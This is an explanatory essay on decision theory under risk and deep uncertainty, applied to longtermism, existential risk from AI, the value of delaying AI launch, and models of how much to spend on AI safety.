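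Omar can do this with his own forecast if he scores a middling future at 50. He has a 70% chance of at least 50 and a 45% chance of 100. With an exponent of 1.5, his forecast is worth 50 × 0.59 + 50 × 0.30, or about 44, compared with its average of 57.5. The extremely bad outcome gets a weight of 41% instead of 30%, and the extremely good one gets 30% instead of 45%. He should therefore sign the treaty that guarantees 50. The treaty is the better choice for any exponent above about 1.27.

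According to Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is not unreasonable but is close to the limit. With that weighting, Sheila's gamble would be worth only 17 birds. An exponent of 1.5 is fairly moderate, since it gives the worse half about 1.8 times the weight of the better half.

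### Choices that no utility curve can explain

A critic could say that Sheila must not really value 100 birds more than twice as much as 49, in which case a curved utility function would explain her choice and she wouldn't need a new rule. This reply fails for a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose between A and B, and then between C and D.

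| Option | Tickets 1 to 89 | Tickets 90 to 99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. But A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By the Independence assumption, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C, however much they value the extra money.

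Risk-weighted utility permits the common pattern of preferring B to A and C to D. If *r*(*x*) = *x*² and $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, B scores 1 and A scores 0.99, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.012. A defender of expected utility can answer that the outcomes are not fully described because they leave out regret, which the utilities should include. On this view, someone who wins nothing after turning down a certain million feels a regret that someone who wins nothing in C does not.

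Because the new rule breaks Independence, it needs scores that measure amounts, such as years of happy life, and not scores made from gambles.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies the rule to *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make that future good. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the best future, 10 billion people live like this at any one time for a billion years. In the worst, the same number of people suffer just as intensely for the same length of time.

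| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with *x*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or one that raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion.

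Preventing extinction has clearly higher expected utility than saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and the charity that works to prevent extinction adds about a billion units of value. Saving the children would add only around seven thousand years of life.

With an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses. The happy future now adds about 3 × 10¹¹ to the total and the middling futures add 10¹¹, but the miserable future subtracts about 15 × 10¹¹. The first charity lowers the total by about 9 million units, and the second raises it by about as much.

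Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism and does not recommend acting on it. He expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the longtermist's values or ethics. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about what to conclude overall, and he hopes the paper won't change where people give their money.

### Which premises carry the result

The reversal comes mainly from how much the risk function reduces the weight of a very small chance of something very good. The weight of the happy future falls from 1,000 to 3 in 100 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises only from 10 to 15 in 100 million.

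The same function makes much less difference for someone who thinks the best future is quite likely. Suppose the best future has a 45% chance and the worst has a 1% chance. The function gives them weights of 30% and 1.5%, so survival still looks far better than extinction. If the worst future is as bad as the best one is good, its chance would have to reach about 21% to cancel out the best.

This doesn't fully protect Omar. On a linear scale, most of his 45% may fall on futures much less valuable than the best one, and his forecast could then resemble Pettigrew's.

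Several of Pettigrew's other numbers are also close to the point where the ranking would change back:

- The exponent has to be above about 1.41. Someone who values Sheila's gamble at more than 38 birds is not cautious enough.
- With an exponent of 1.5, the miserable future needs a probability above about 4 in 100 million. Pettigrew gives it 10 in 100 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three.
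- The best future can't be much better than the worst is bad. If great art and science made the happy future nearly three times as valuable, preventing extinction would win again. With an exponent of 1.6, they would have to make it about nine times as valuable.

Pettigrew gets the same ranking whatever the chance of extinction this century, including at 1% and at Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. Changing how much a donation affects that chance doesn't alter the ranking either.

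Counting animals and digital minds may not strengthen the longtermist's case, since a long future could contain vast numbers of them in misery. Pettigrew points out that life for livestock has become much worse over the centuries in which human life has improved.

### Whose attitude to risk counts

The argument so far applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew also argues that everyone should choose this way when the choice affects other people.

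Pettigrew thinks a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Suppose eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and the leader has to decide for all of them without asking. Five would accept the danger for a chance of reaching the summit, and three would rather go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down. By the same reasoning, even a donor who likes risk should use a cautious risk function for decisions about humanity's future, because most people are averse to risk and future people probably will be too.

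Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, offer a simpler explanation of the climbing case. They suggest people think the leader should turn back because it is wrong to impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't consented. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious the patient is. On Pettigrew's account, the patient's possible caution seems to count against the operation.

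They also argue that the principle becomes unworkable when a choice affects who will exist, because it can imply that whichever option a person picks, they should have picked the other. For example, a woman can have one child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would be sure of a merely satisfying life, but would grow up to love risk. If she has the first child, the only person affected would favor the safe option she rejected. If she has the second, that child would favor the gamble.

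Any policy with large effects on the long-run future will also change who is born and what they are like. Pettigrew answers that we can still avoid a risk if every population that might exist would reject it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold.

Mogensen objects that respecting other people's attitudes conflicts with maximizing total welfare. In one example, two people have the preferences that Allais described. One policy gives B to the first person and C to the second, so each gets the gamble they prefer. The other policy gives them A and D. Whichever of the 100 tickets is drawn, both policies give out the same two prizes, though sometimes to different people. Someone who cares only about total welfare therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, but respecting the two people's attitudes requires choosing the first.

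Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a decision-maker has to justify the risk function to other people, but not necessarily the choice itself. Utilitarianism is about which outcomes are best. If several attitudes to risk are rational, it doesn't settle which one to use, so a utilitarian can adopt the attitude of the people affected. Mogensen answers that the requirement to justify the risk function must still come from some moral concern other than producing good outcomes, and a strict utilitarian recognizes no such concern.

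His second objection is harder to avoid. To respect a person's attitude to risk, we have to work out how good a gamble is *for that person*. But someone who exists in only some of the outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't work this out for them. Almost everyone in Pettigrew's long futures is in this position.

Mogensen shows a problem with grouping the outcomes by which people exist, working out how good each group is for those people, and then applying the risk function again across the groups. In an example with three equally likely outcomes, adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome, and changing nothing else, lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56.

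These objections seriously weaken the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. They do not count against a donor who is personally averse to risk and thinks this attitude should also guide moral choices.

### Working on the worst future directly

The best reply to that donor is that nearly all the futures Pettigrew's second charity prevents are middling or happy. The charity raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, but it lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about 1 in a trillion.

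Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor could instead work to prevent whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, a given cut in the chance of the worst future is better if that probability moves to the happy and middling futures than if it moves to extinction.

Some threats may be so persistent that direct work achieves very little. But a peaceful end to humanity is not a realistic alternative, because people want children and a voluntary movement would need everyone to join. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that any means likely to work would involve violence or disaster, and would also make a miserable future more likely for the survivors. Pettigrew's model leaves out this added risk, because in the model the second charity lowers the chance of every other future by the same proportion.

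Pettigrew also considers a version in which both charities spend some of their money on making surviving futures better. With a risk-aversion exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice once this spending has even a modest effect. With an exponent of 2, it remains the worse choice even when the spending makes better futures much more likely. A very cautious donor therefore can't rely on ordinary extinction-prevention work and has a strong reason to prioritize avoiding the worst futures.

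### The case against risk-weighted rules

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which the rule has a strange result. Civilizations on Earth and a second planet have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², a single civilization is worth −100 + 200 × 0.49 = −2, so a cautious humanity would prefer no civilization on either planet.

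Humanity can die out now and leave the second planet alone, which is worth −2. Or it can wait, with a 50% chance of gaining the ability to prevent the other civilization as well, and die out afterward. Waiting gives a 15% chance of −100, a 50% chance of 0 and a 35% chance of 100. Under the rule, this is worth −15.5, so humanity should not wait, even though it would want to use the ability if it gained it. This happens because adding a middle outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

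A second objection is that people make many choices over a lifetime. If Shapwick Heath guaranteed 40 species, Sheila would choose it over a single visit to Leighton Moss, which she values at 25 with the function *x*². But if she planned eight trips at once, each with an independent chance of success, she would choose Leighton Moss, because she values eight visits there at about 321 and eight visits to Shapwick Heath would give her 320 sightings. Good and bad luck tend to even out, so a cautious person who plans ahead often makes the same choices as someone who maximizes the average.

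Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, finds that this convergence can fail when the stakes of a decision are particularly high, when the options have the same average, or when few decisions remain. A choice that could end civilization has extremely high stakes and may leave no later choices over which good and bad luck could average out. The objection therefore applies well to birdwatchers and to donors who make many small gifts, but it does little to show how much risk humanity should take with its own survival.

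Pettigrew and the philosopher Rachael Briggs once argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies to both and still holds that rational people can follow the risk-weighted rule. The question remains open, but a forecaster tempted by the rule can calculate both values, as Omar did with 57.5 and 44, and see whether the decision changes.

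### When one number seems too precise

Both rules assume that the forecaster can give each outcome an exact probability. Nadia might be unable to defend anything more exact than "between 40% and 70%" for the chance that a surviving civilization would be good.

Philosophers use the term *imprecise probabilities* for a range or set of probabilities held in place of a single number. Nadia could average several possible risks if she had a probability for each being the true one, but here she has no such weights.

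Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good surviving civilization 100 and a bad one −100. If a surviving civilization has a chance *p* of being good, survival has an expected value of 100*p* − 100 × (1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. This is −20 when *p* is 40% and 40 when *p* is 70%, so Nadia can't tell whether saving civilization would make things better or worse on average.

### Rules for choosing with a range

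Nadia now has a budget and four ways to use it. She can fund a project that saves a civilization which would otherwise die out. She can help people alive now, which is worth 5 whatever happens later. She can split the money between the two, which gets half the value of each but loses 1 point to administration. Or she can do nothing.

| Option | Expected value at 40% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|
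| Save civilization | −20 | 40 |
| Help people now | 5 | 5 |
| Split the money | −8.5 | 21.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for making decisions with vague probabilities, and four of them each give a different answer here.

*Gamma-maximin* means choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Nadia would help people now, because the lowest expected value of doing so is 5, compared with −20, −8.5 and 0 for the other options. *Gamma-maximax* means choosing the option with the highest possible expected value, so she would save civilization, which could have an expected value of 40.

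Under *maximality*, Nadia may choose any option unless a single other option is better at every probability in her range. This rules out doing nothing, since helping people now is always 5 points better, and leaves the other three options. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum question for people who doubt this approach, presents maximality as a natural extension of expected value.

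*E-admissibility* is stricter than maximality because it requires an option to be best, or tied for best, at some probability in the range. Helping people now is best when *p* is below 52.5%, and saving civilization is best above that. Splitting the money is never best, so it fails this test. It passes under maximality only because no *single* alternative is better at every probability in the range.

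In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three decision rules: Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. They note that all three give the same answer as expected utility when the range of probabilities shrinks to one number. The choice between them therefore matters only to people who hold a range.

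Gamma-maximin is simple and cautious, but it ignores everything in the range except the lowest expected value. If the chance of a good civilization lay between 49% and 99%, saving civilization would be worth between −2 and 98, and Nadia would still have to take the certain 5. Gamma-maximax is just as extreme, because it considers only the highest expected value. With a range of 1% to 53%, the project would be worth between −98 and 6, and Nadia would have to fund it for at most 1 extra point.

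E-admissibility avoids both mistakes and rules out the wasteful split. It is therefore the most attractive of the four rules in this example, but Nadia can't use it to choose between the two remaining projects. All four rules also depend on the endpoints of the range, and a person who found 55% too precise may find 40% and 70% no easier to defend.

### Why ignorance does not mean even odds

If Nadia has no idea whether a surviving civilization would be good, giving every possibility equal probability produces an answer that depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she divides them into just good and bad, each gets 50%, and the expected value of survival is exactly 0.

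Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf. You know only that each book has a cover of a single color. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and treat them as equally likely, red has a 50% chance. If you divide them into ten equally likely colors, red has a 10% chance, even though you have learned nothing new.

Forecasts about AI have the same problem if they treat every possibility as equally likely without using any evidence about AI. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50%. If survival is divided into good and bad, extinction gets 33%. With the five outcomes in the survey of AI researchers, "extremely bad" gets 20%. If every number of people alive in 2100 from zero to ten billion is equally likely, the chance that there are none is about 1 in 10 billion.

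Greaves accepts even odds where a real symmetry between the possibilities makes them reasonable. If all you know about a coin is that it has two sides, 50% for heads seems right, because any reason to favor heads applies equally to tails. Doctors and scientists also rely on some assumption of this sort when they begin to interpret their data.

AI going well and AI going badly are not symmetric in this way. The arguments for each are about different things, such as how fast medicine could advance and how hard it is to control a system smarter than its makers. Such arguments can be inconclusive without being equally strong.

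### Cluelessness

The difference between these two kinds of ignorance is central to Greaves's account of *cluelessness*, the worry that we can't tell which of our actions have better consequences overall.

If you help an old woman across the road, you delay her, yourself and many other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a small delay will probably change which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your help. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't reliably cancel out, because the sum of many independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad, tends to get further from zero as more are added, growing roughly with the square root of their number.

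You have almost no idea whether helping a woman across the road will turn out for the best. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator two centuries from now, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These stories therefore cancel out in the expected value, and you should help her.

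Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large, systematic effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, and this effect could outweigh the direct benefit. The arguments on the two sides don't cancel out because they aren't symmetrical.

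Omar could face the same difficulty when he considers donating to AI safety research. The research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI systems reliable enough for companies to sell them sooner, or help a bad government keep control of them.

Greaves suggests that a clueless person may have imprecise probabilities, with different actions being best at different probabilities in the range. Greaves considers three standards for choosing in that case. The most liberal, maximality, allows any of these actions. The most restrictive allows an action only if it is best at every probability in the range, so Nadia would do wrong whatever she chose. Under the third, an action that is best at some probabilities but not others is neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong.

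Greaves thinks the third comes closest to explaining why such decisions are so uncomfortable. When people know two options are equally good, they choose at random and don't worry about it. But many would-be donors give less than they otherwise would, or nothing, because they fear their money might do harm.

Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that the liberal standard conflicts with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to assess. Under this standard, one charity ranks above another only if it is better at every probability in the range, and long-run effects can easily prevent that. Mogensen concludes that we have no convincing decision theory that gives proper weight to both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty.

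Longtermists often reply that reducing existential risk is an exception, because its long-run expected value is clearly positive. *The Cluelessness Objection* discusses this reply and notes that it would still be surprising if we had no idea whether to save lives today. The exception is also less secure than it sounds, because Nadia's range puts the value of survival between −20 and 40. To claim that preventing extinction is clearly good, a person needs a reason to keep the whole probability range above 50%, or to think that good futures would be much better than bad futures would be bad.

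### Settling on a number anyway

The most direct response is to pick a probability, calculate the expected value and act on it. Greaves presents this as the sceptic's answer to complex cluelessness and allows that it may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Mogensen was more critical and called this approach naive, on the grounds that no precise value can reasonably summarize uncertainty this deep.

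One argument for settling on a single probability is that people who don't can pass up a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga made an argument of this kind in 2010. Suppose Nadia can accept a bet that pays $12 if civilization turns out good and costs her $10 if it turns out bad. If the chance of a good outcome is 40%, the bet loses $1.20 on average, and if it is 70%, the bet gains $5.40, so she may refuse it. She is then offered the opposite bet, which costs $10 if the outcome is good and pays $12 if it is bad. Its average ranges from a gain of $3.20 at 40% to a loss of $3.40 at 70%, so she may refuse that too. But together the two bets would have made her $2 whether civilization turned out good or bad.

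Nobody with a single probability would refuse both. The first bet is worth taking if *p* is above about 45%, and the second if *p* is below about 55%, so at every probability at least one is worth taking.

The reply is that if Nadia knows both bets are coming, she should consider them together. Accepting both is then $2 better than refusing both at every probability in her range, so maximality rules out refusing both. The original argument is stronger when she doesn't know what choices lie ahead, as is usual in policy and in life.

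Everyday decisions are a second reason to settle on a number. People choose jobs and decide whether to have children when there are strong considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves observes that most people make a sensible judgment and act on it, and that someone who was unable to decide every time would seem unwell. If this kind of judgment is good enough for those choices, it may also be good enough for a donation.

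Someone can give a single probability and still make clear how little evidence supports it. A probability is *fragile* if a modest amount of new evidence would change it a lot. Nadia could say 55% and add that she wouldn't be surprised to be at 40% or 70% after a month of study. She can use the 55% to decide how to act today, and its fragility to judge how much the month of study might be worth.

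The drawback is that a single number can make a choice look more settled than it is. Helping people now is worth 5, while saving civilization is worth 4 at a probability of 52% and 6 at 53%. Nadia has no evidence that could distinguish 52% from 53%, so choosing by the number here is no better than tossing a coin.

She can make the vagueness matter less by starting with the break-even probability, 52.5%. To choose between the two projects, she only needs to judge whether the probability is above that. If she leans toward "above", someone who insists on a single number would have her choose the project to save civilization. Under maximality and E-admissibility she may also choose it, but she can't say that a donor who helped people now made a mistake.

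## Choosing which action to take

Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to flood a town with four meters of seawater or to turn out to sea. A four-meter wall could make sense, and so could no wall, but a two-meter wall built for the average flood would not. If the hurricane hit, water would pour over the wall, and if it missed, the town would have paid for a wall it didn't need.

People who think AI will probably go either very well or very badly should work out how well each plan would do in each future, and then average those results. They would be making a mistake if they prepared for a middling future because it matches the average of their forecast.

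### Plans for one extreme, both or neither

Suppose Omar runs a foundation and narrows his forecast to two equally likely cases. Either advanced AI will be very hard to control, or it will be easy to control and the main problem will be sharing its benefits. He scores five plans by how much good each would do. (The scores are invented.)

| Plan | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control | Average |
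|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for modest change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fund only safety research | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Fund only work on sharing the benefits | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Spend half on each | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Help governments respond faster to either problem | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The plan for modest change might include retraining some office workers, which would help a lot if the outcome were middling but would hardly matter if it were very good or very bad.

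The split scores 35 in the table on the assumption that half the money does half the good. On that assumption, a split can never average more than the better of the two plans it combines. The split does better if the first dollars do more good than later ones. If the good done grows with the square root of the money, half the budget achieves 71% of the full result, and the split averages almost 50, the highest of the five. But some projects are useless until they are finished. If both projects in the split need the whole budget, the split achieves nothing in either case.

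With the table's current numbers, helping governments respond has the highest average, although it is not the best plan in any single future. It keeps that lead only while Omar is quite unsure which future will arrive. If he becomes more than about 56% confident that AI will be hard to control, safety research has the higher average.

Omar can tell whether a plan is robust or only suited to a middling outcome by asking what it would achieve if AI goes very well and what it would achieve if AI goes very badly. The two kinds of plan are easy to confuse because neither bets on an extreme.

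### Splitting an action's effect in two

Omar's table treats the future as something that happens to him, but some actions change which future arrives. They can make a catastrophe less likely, or they can make the future better if no catastrophe happens. Forethought separates these effects with a formula. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it, with catastrophe itself valued at 0. If *P*₀ and *K*₀ are the values when a person wastes their money, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the values when they spend it on some project, the project's benefit is

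(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Forethought calls the first term the project's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. The expected value of the future is like the area of a rectangle *P* wide and *K* high. Reducing risk makes the rectangle wider, and improving the futures in which we survive makes it taller.

The formula leaves out any change in how bad the catastrophes are. Someone who worries about futures worse than extinction has to count that change separately.

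In an example from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, where survival means avoiding a near-total loss of value. The futures in which it survives are on average 10% as good as the best feasible one. On the scale from 0 to 100, the future then has an expected value of 8.

| Change | Chance of survival | Average value if we survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
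| None | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Surviving futures get slightly better | 80% | 12.5 | 10 |
| Surviving futures get much better | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| Surviving futures become the best feasible | 80% | 100 | 80 |

If the chance of survival is 80% and the surviving futures are worth an average of 10 points out of 100, removing the entire risk adds 2 points of expected value. Raising the average from 10 to 12.5 would add the same amount. Raising it to 100 would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. If the chance of survival is 99% and the surviving futures are worth only 1 point, perfecting them adds almost 10,000 times as much as removing the risk.

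These ratios come almost entirely from the assumption that surviving futures will be poor compared with the best one. Omar's forecast gives the opposite result. If his extremely bad outcome is extinction and a middling future scores 50, his forecast implies a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe and an average score of about 82 for the surviving futures. Removing the risk would then add about 25 points, and perfecting the surviving futures would add 12.5. But Omar would have to agree with MacAskill if he moved to a linear scale on which most of his "extremely good" futures score close to 0.

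MacAskill adds that a world that needs saving is probably worse than average, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile. Suppose the futures in the rescued 20% are worth only 5 each. Certain survival then raises the total from 8 to only 9, rather than to 10. In the formula, the existential impact is still 2, but the average value of surviving futures falls from 10 to 9, so the trajectory impact is −1.

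### What a donation can change

A large problem may be a bad one to work on if nobody can do much about it. With MacAskill's figures, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 to the total, and a point of quality adds 0.8. A donor should therefore fund work on survival only if the same money would raise survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise quality.

Nobody has measured either rate. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against working to improve the futures in which we survive is that we may not be able to, and for that reason he considers the two kinds of work roughly equal in priority. Few people work on quality, which is a point in its favor. Most people care far more about disasters that could kill them and their families than about how good civilization will be in the distant future, so the easiest improvements may still be available.

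The improvements also have to last. A good law adds almost nothing to a future of a billion years if the next government repeals it. Forethought looks for actions that affect lock-in. Some would delay lock-in, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties on the rights of digital minds that expire unless countries renew them. Others would improve what gets locked in, for instance by preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. It can be hard to tell whether such actions will help. An expiry date, for example, can end good treaties as well as bad ones.

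### When to follow Maxipok

Bostrom's rule, Maxipok, is to raise *P* and ignore *K*, which avoids this comparison. The rule is clearly right under the all-or-nothing forecast, because every future in which humanity survives already scores 100.

A forecast can have two sharp peaks and still not support Maxipok. Suppose there is a 30% chance of extinction, which scores 0, and a 70% chance of a future that scores 30 because most of the universe goes to people who use it badly. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the expected score from 21 to 30. Raising the upper peak from 30 to 43 would help about as much. Maxipok needs the upper peak to be either near the top of the scale or impossible to move, which is why Dichotomy includes the claim that no action can put the future anywhere other than the two peaks.

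Forethought's hypothetical *Strong World Government* case shows how the rule can go wrong. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

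If the future without this government has a value of 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Following Maxipok would mean accepting it, because that removes the risk, even though refusing has the higher expected value. Accepting has an existential impact of +0.01 but a trajectory impact of −0.05. It would be the better choice only if the government removed a risk of more than 5%.

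A defender of Maxipok could say that the example is too simple, because a government like this might also prevent wars, or might lead to a loss much larger than 5%. That may be true, but this argument requires estimating how good the surviving futures would be, which followers of Maxipok are supposed to ignore.

Another defense of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, so the 5% loss wouldn't last. Forethought replies that this would justify a narrower rule: maximize the chance that a civilization originating with humans survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would satisfy that rule, so the rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment. Most defenders of Maxipok would not welcome that result.

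### The value of waiting

People can often postpone a decision until they know more. Suppose launching a powerful AI has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 0, while the status quo is worth 60. Launching now is worth 70 on average, so people should launch if they can't postpone the decision.

If they could first find out which result a launch would have, they would launch in the good case and keep the status quo in the bad one. The average would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. Finding out is worth 18 points, so people should wait for the answer if waiting loses fewer points than that. In Bostrom's models, delays are worthwhile because safety work makes the launch less dangerous. In this example the danger stays the same, and people gain only by learning how large it is.

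The 18 points also depend on the launch being irreversible. If people could switch off a failed AI and return to a world worth 60, they could launch it to learn whether it was safe. A permanent ban is also irreversible and gives up the future worth 100 even if the AI would have been safe, whereas a temporary halt lets people decide later whether to launch the AI or ban it.

Real tests are less reliable than this. If a safety test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever case is true, people who follow its result get 83.4 on average, so the test is worth 13.4 points. Evidence is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change what people do. A test that is right only 60% of the time is therefore worth nothing here, because a bad result would lower the chance of success from 70% to about 61%, and launching would still be worth slightly more than the status quo.

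### Irreversible harm and slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some sectors that had already switched could not then switch back, and the harm would be greater the more capable the technology had become.

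Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In one example, that probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Society should adopt AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and add others as it becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

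The best pace of adoption is very slow. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the new one. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years.

In the model, faster growth in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. If the damage would be smaller than that, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Slower adoption makes sense in the first case because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so losing a few early years of use matters less. This caution doesn't come from a dislike of risk, since the model uses only average outcomes.

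Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

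The model assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. That is plausible for some kinds of misuse, which people could notice early. Other harms may appear only when people use a system, so learning about them while waiting would require trials. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it on a limited scale. After a test, the regulator would release the system or withdraw it.

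### When waiting does not help

If today's AI systems are too weak to take over the world, twenty years without a takeover are little evidence of what a much stronger system would do. In that case, waiting helps only if researchers use the time to study systems close to the dangerous level or to develop theories that apply to stronger systems.

Waiting can itself be dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that the years before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and of war between great powers, and that superintelligence might end both risks. In the launch example, waiting for a perfect answer is worth 88 only if civilization survives the wait. If launching now would end the other dangers, waiting is better as long as the total risk of civilization being destroyed during the wait is below about 20%.

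A rival might also launch first. If a careless rival's launch would be worth 40 on average, waiting for a perfect answer is better only if the chance of that launch is below 37.5%. So a halt that binds every developer can be a good idea even when a halt by one company is not.

Even a general halt could fail. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the summary of a July interview with Rob Wiblin, describes how a halt might let computer chips pile up and leave many developers just below the forbidden level, ready to race when the ban ends. Ord thinks a long ban could also have the opposite effect, by coming to seem normal and discouraging investment. He favors a ban that stays in place until society decides to lift it, rather than a pause that ends automatically. Such a ban fits the argument for waiting, which assumes that someone will look at the evidence before launching.

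Delay also has ordinary economic costs. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. Uncertainty about future rules can discourage useful inventions along with harmful ones.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People can fund safety research while they wait. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer.

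US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, the $100,000 is roughly 5% of GDP per person a year. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

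This estimate assumes that the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it works less well. In the main case, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP over the ten years and reduces the risk to 0.67%.

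| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also care about a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

All the rows except the last count only people alive today, so the case for spending doesn't depend on longtermism.

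The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. Below 1, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In the main case the product is about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

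Jones also solves the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

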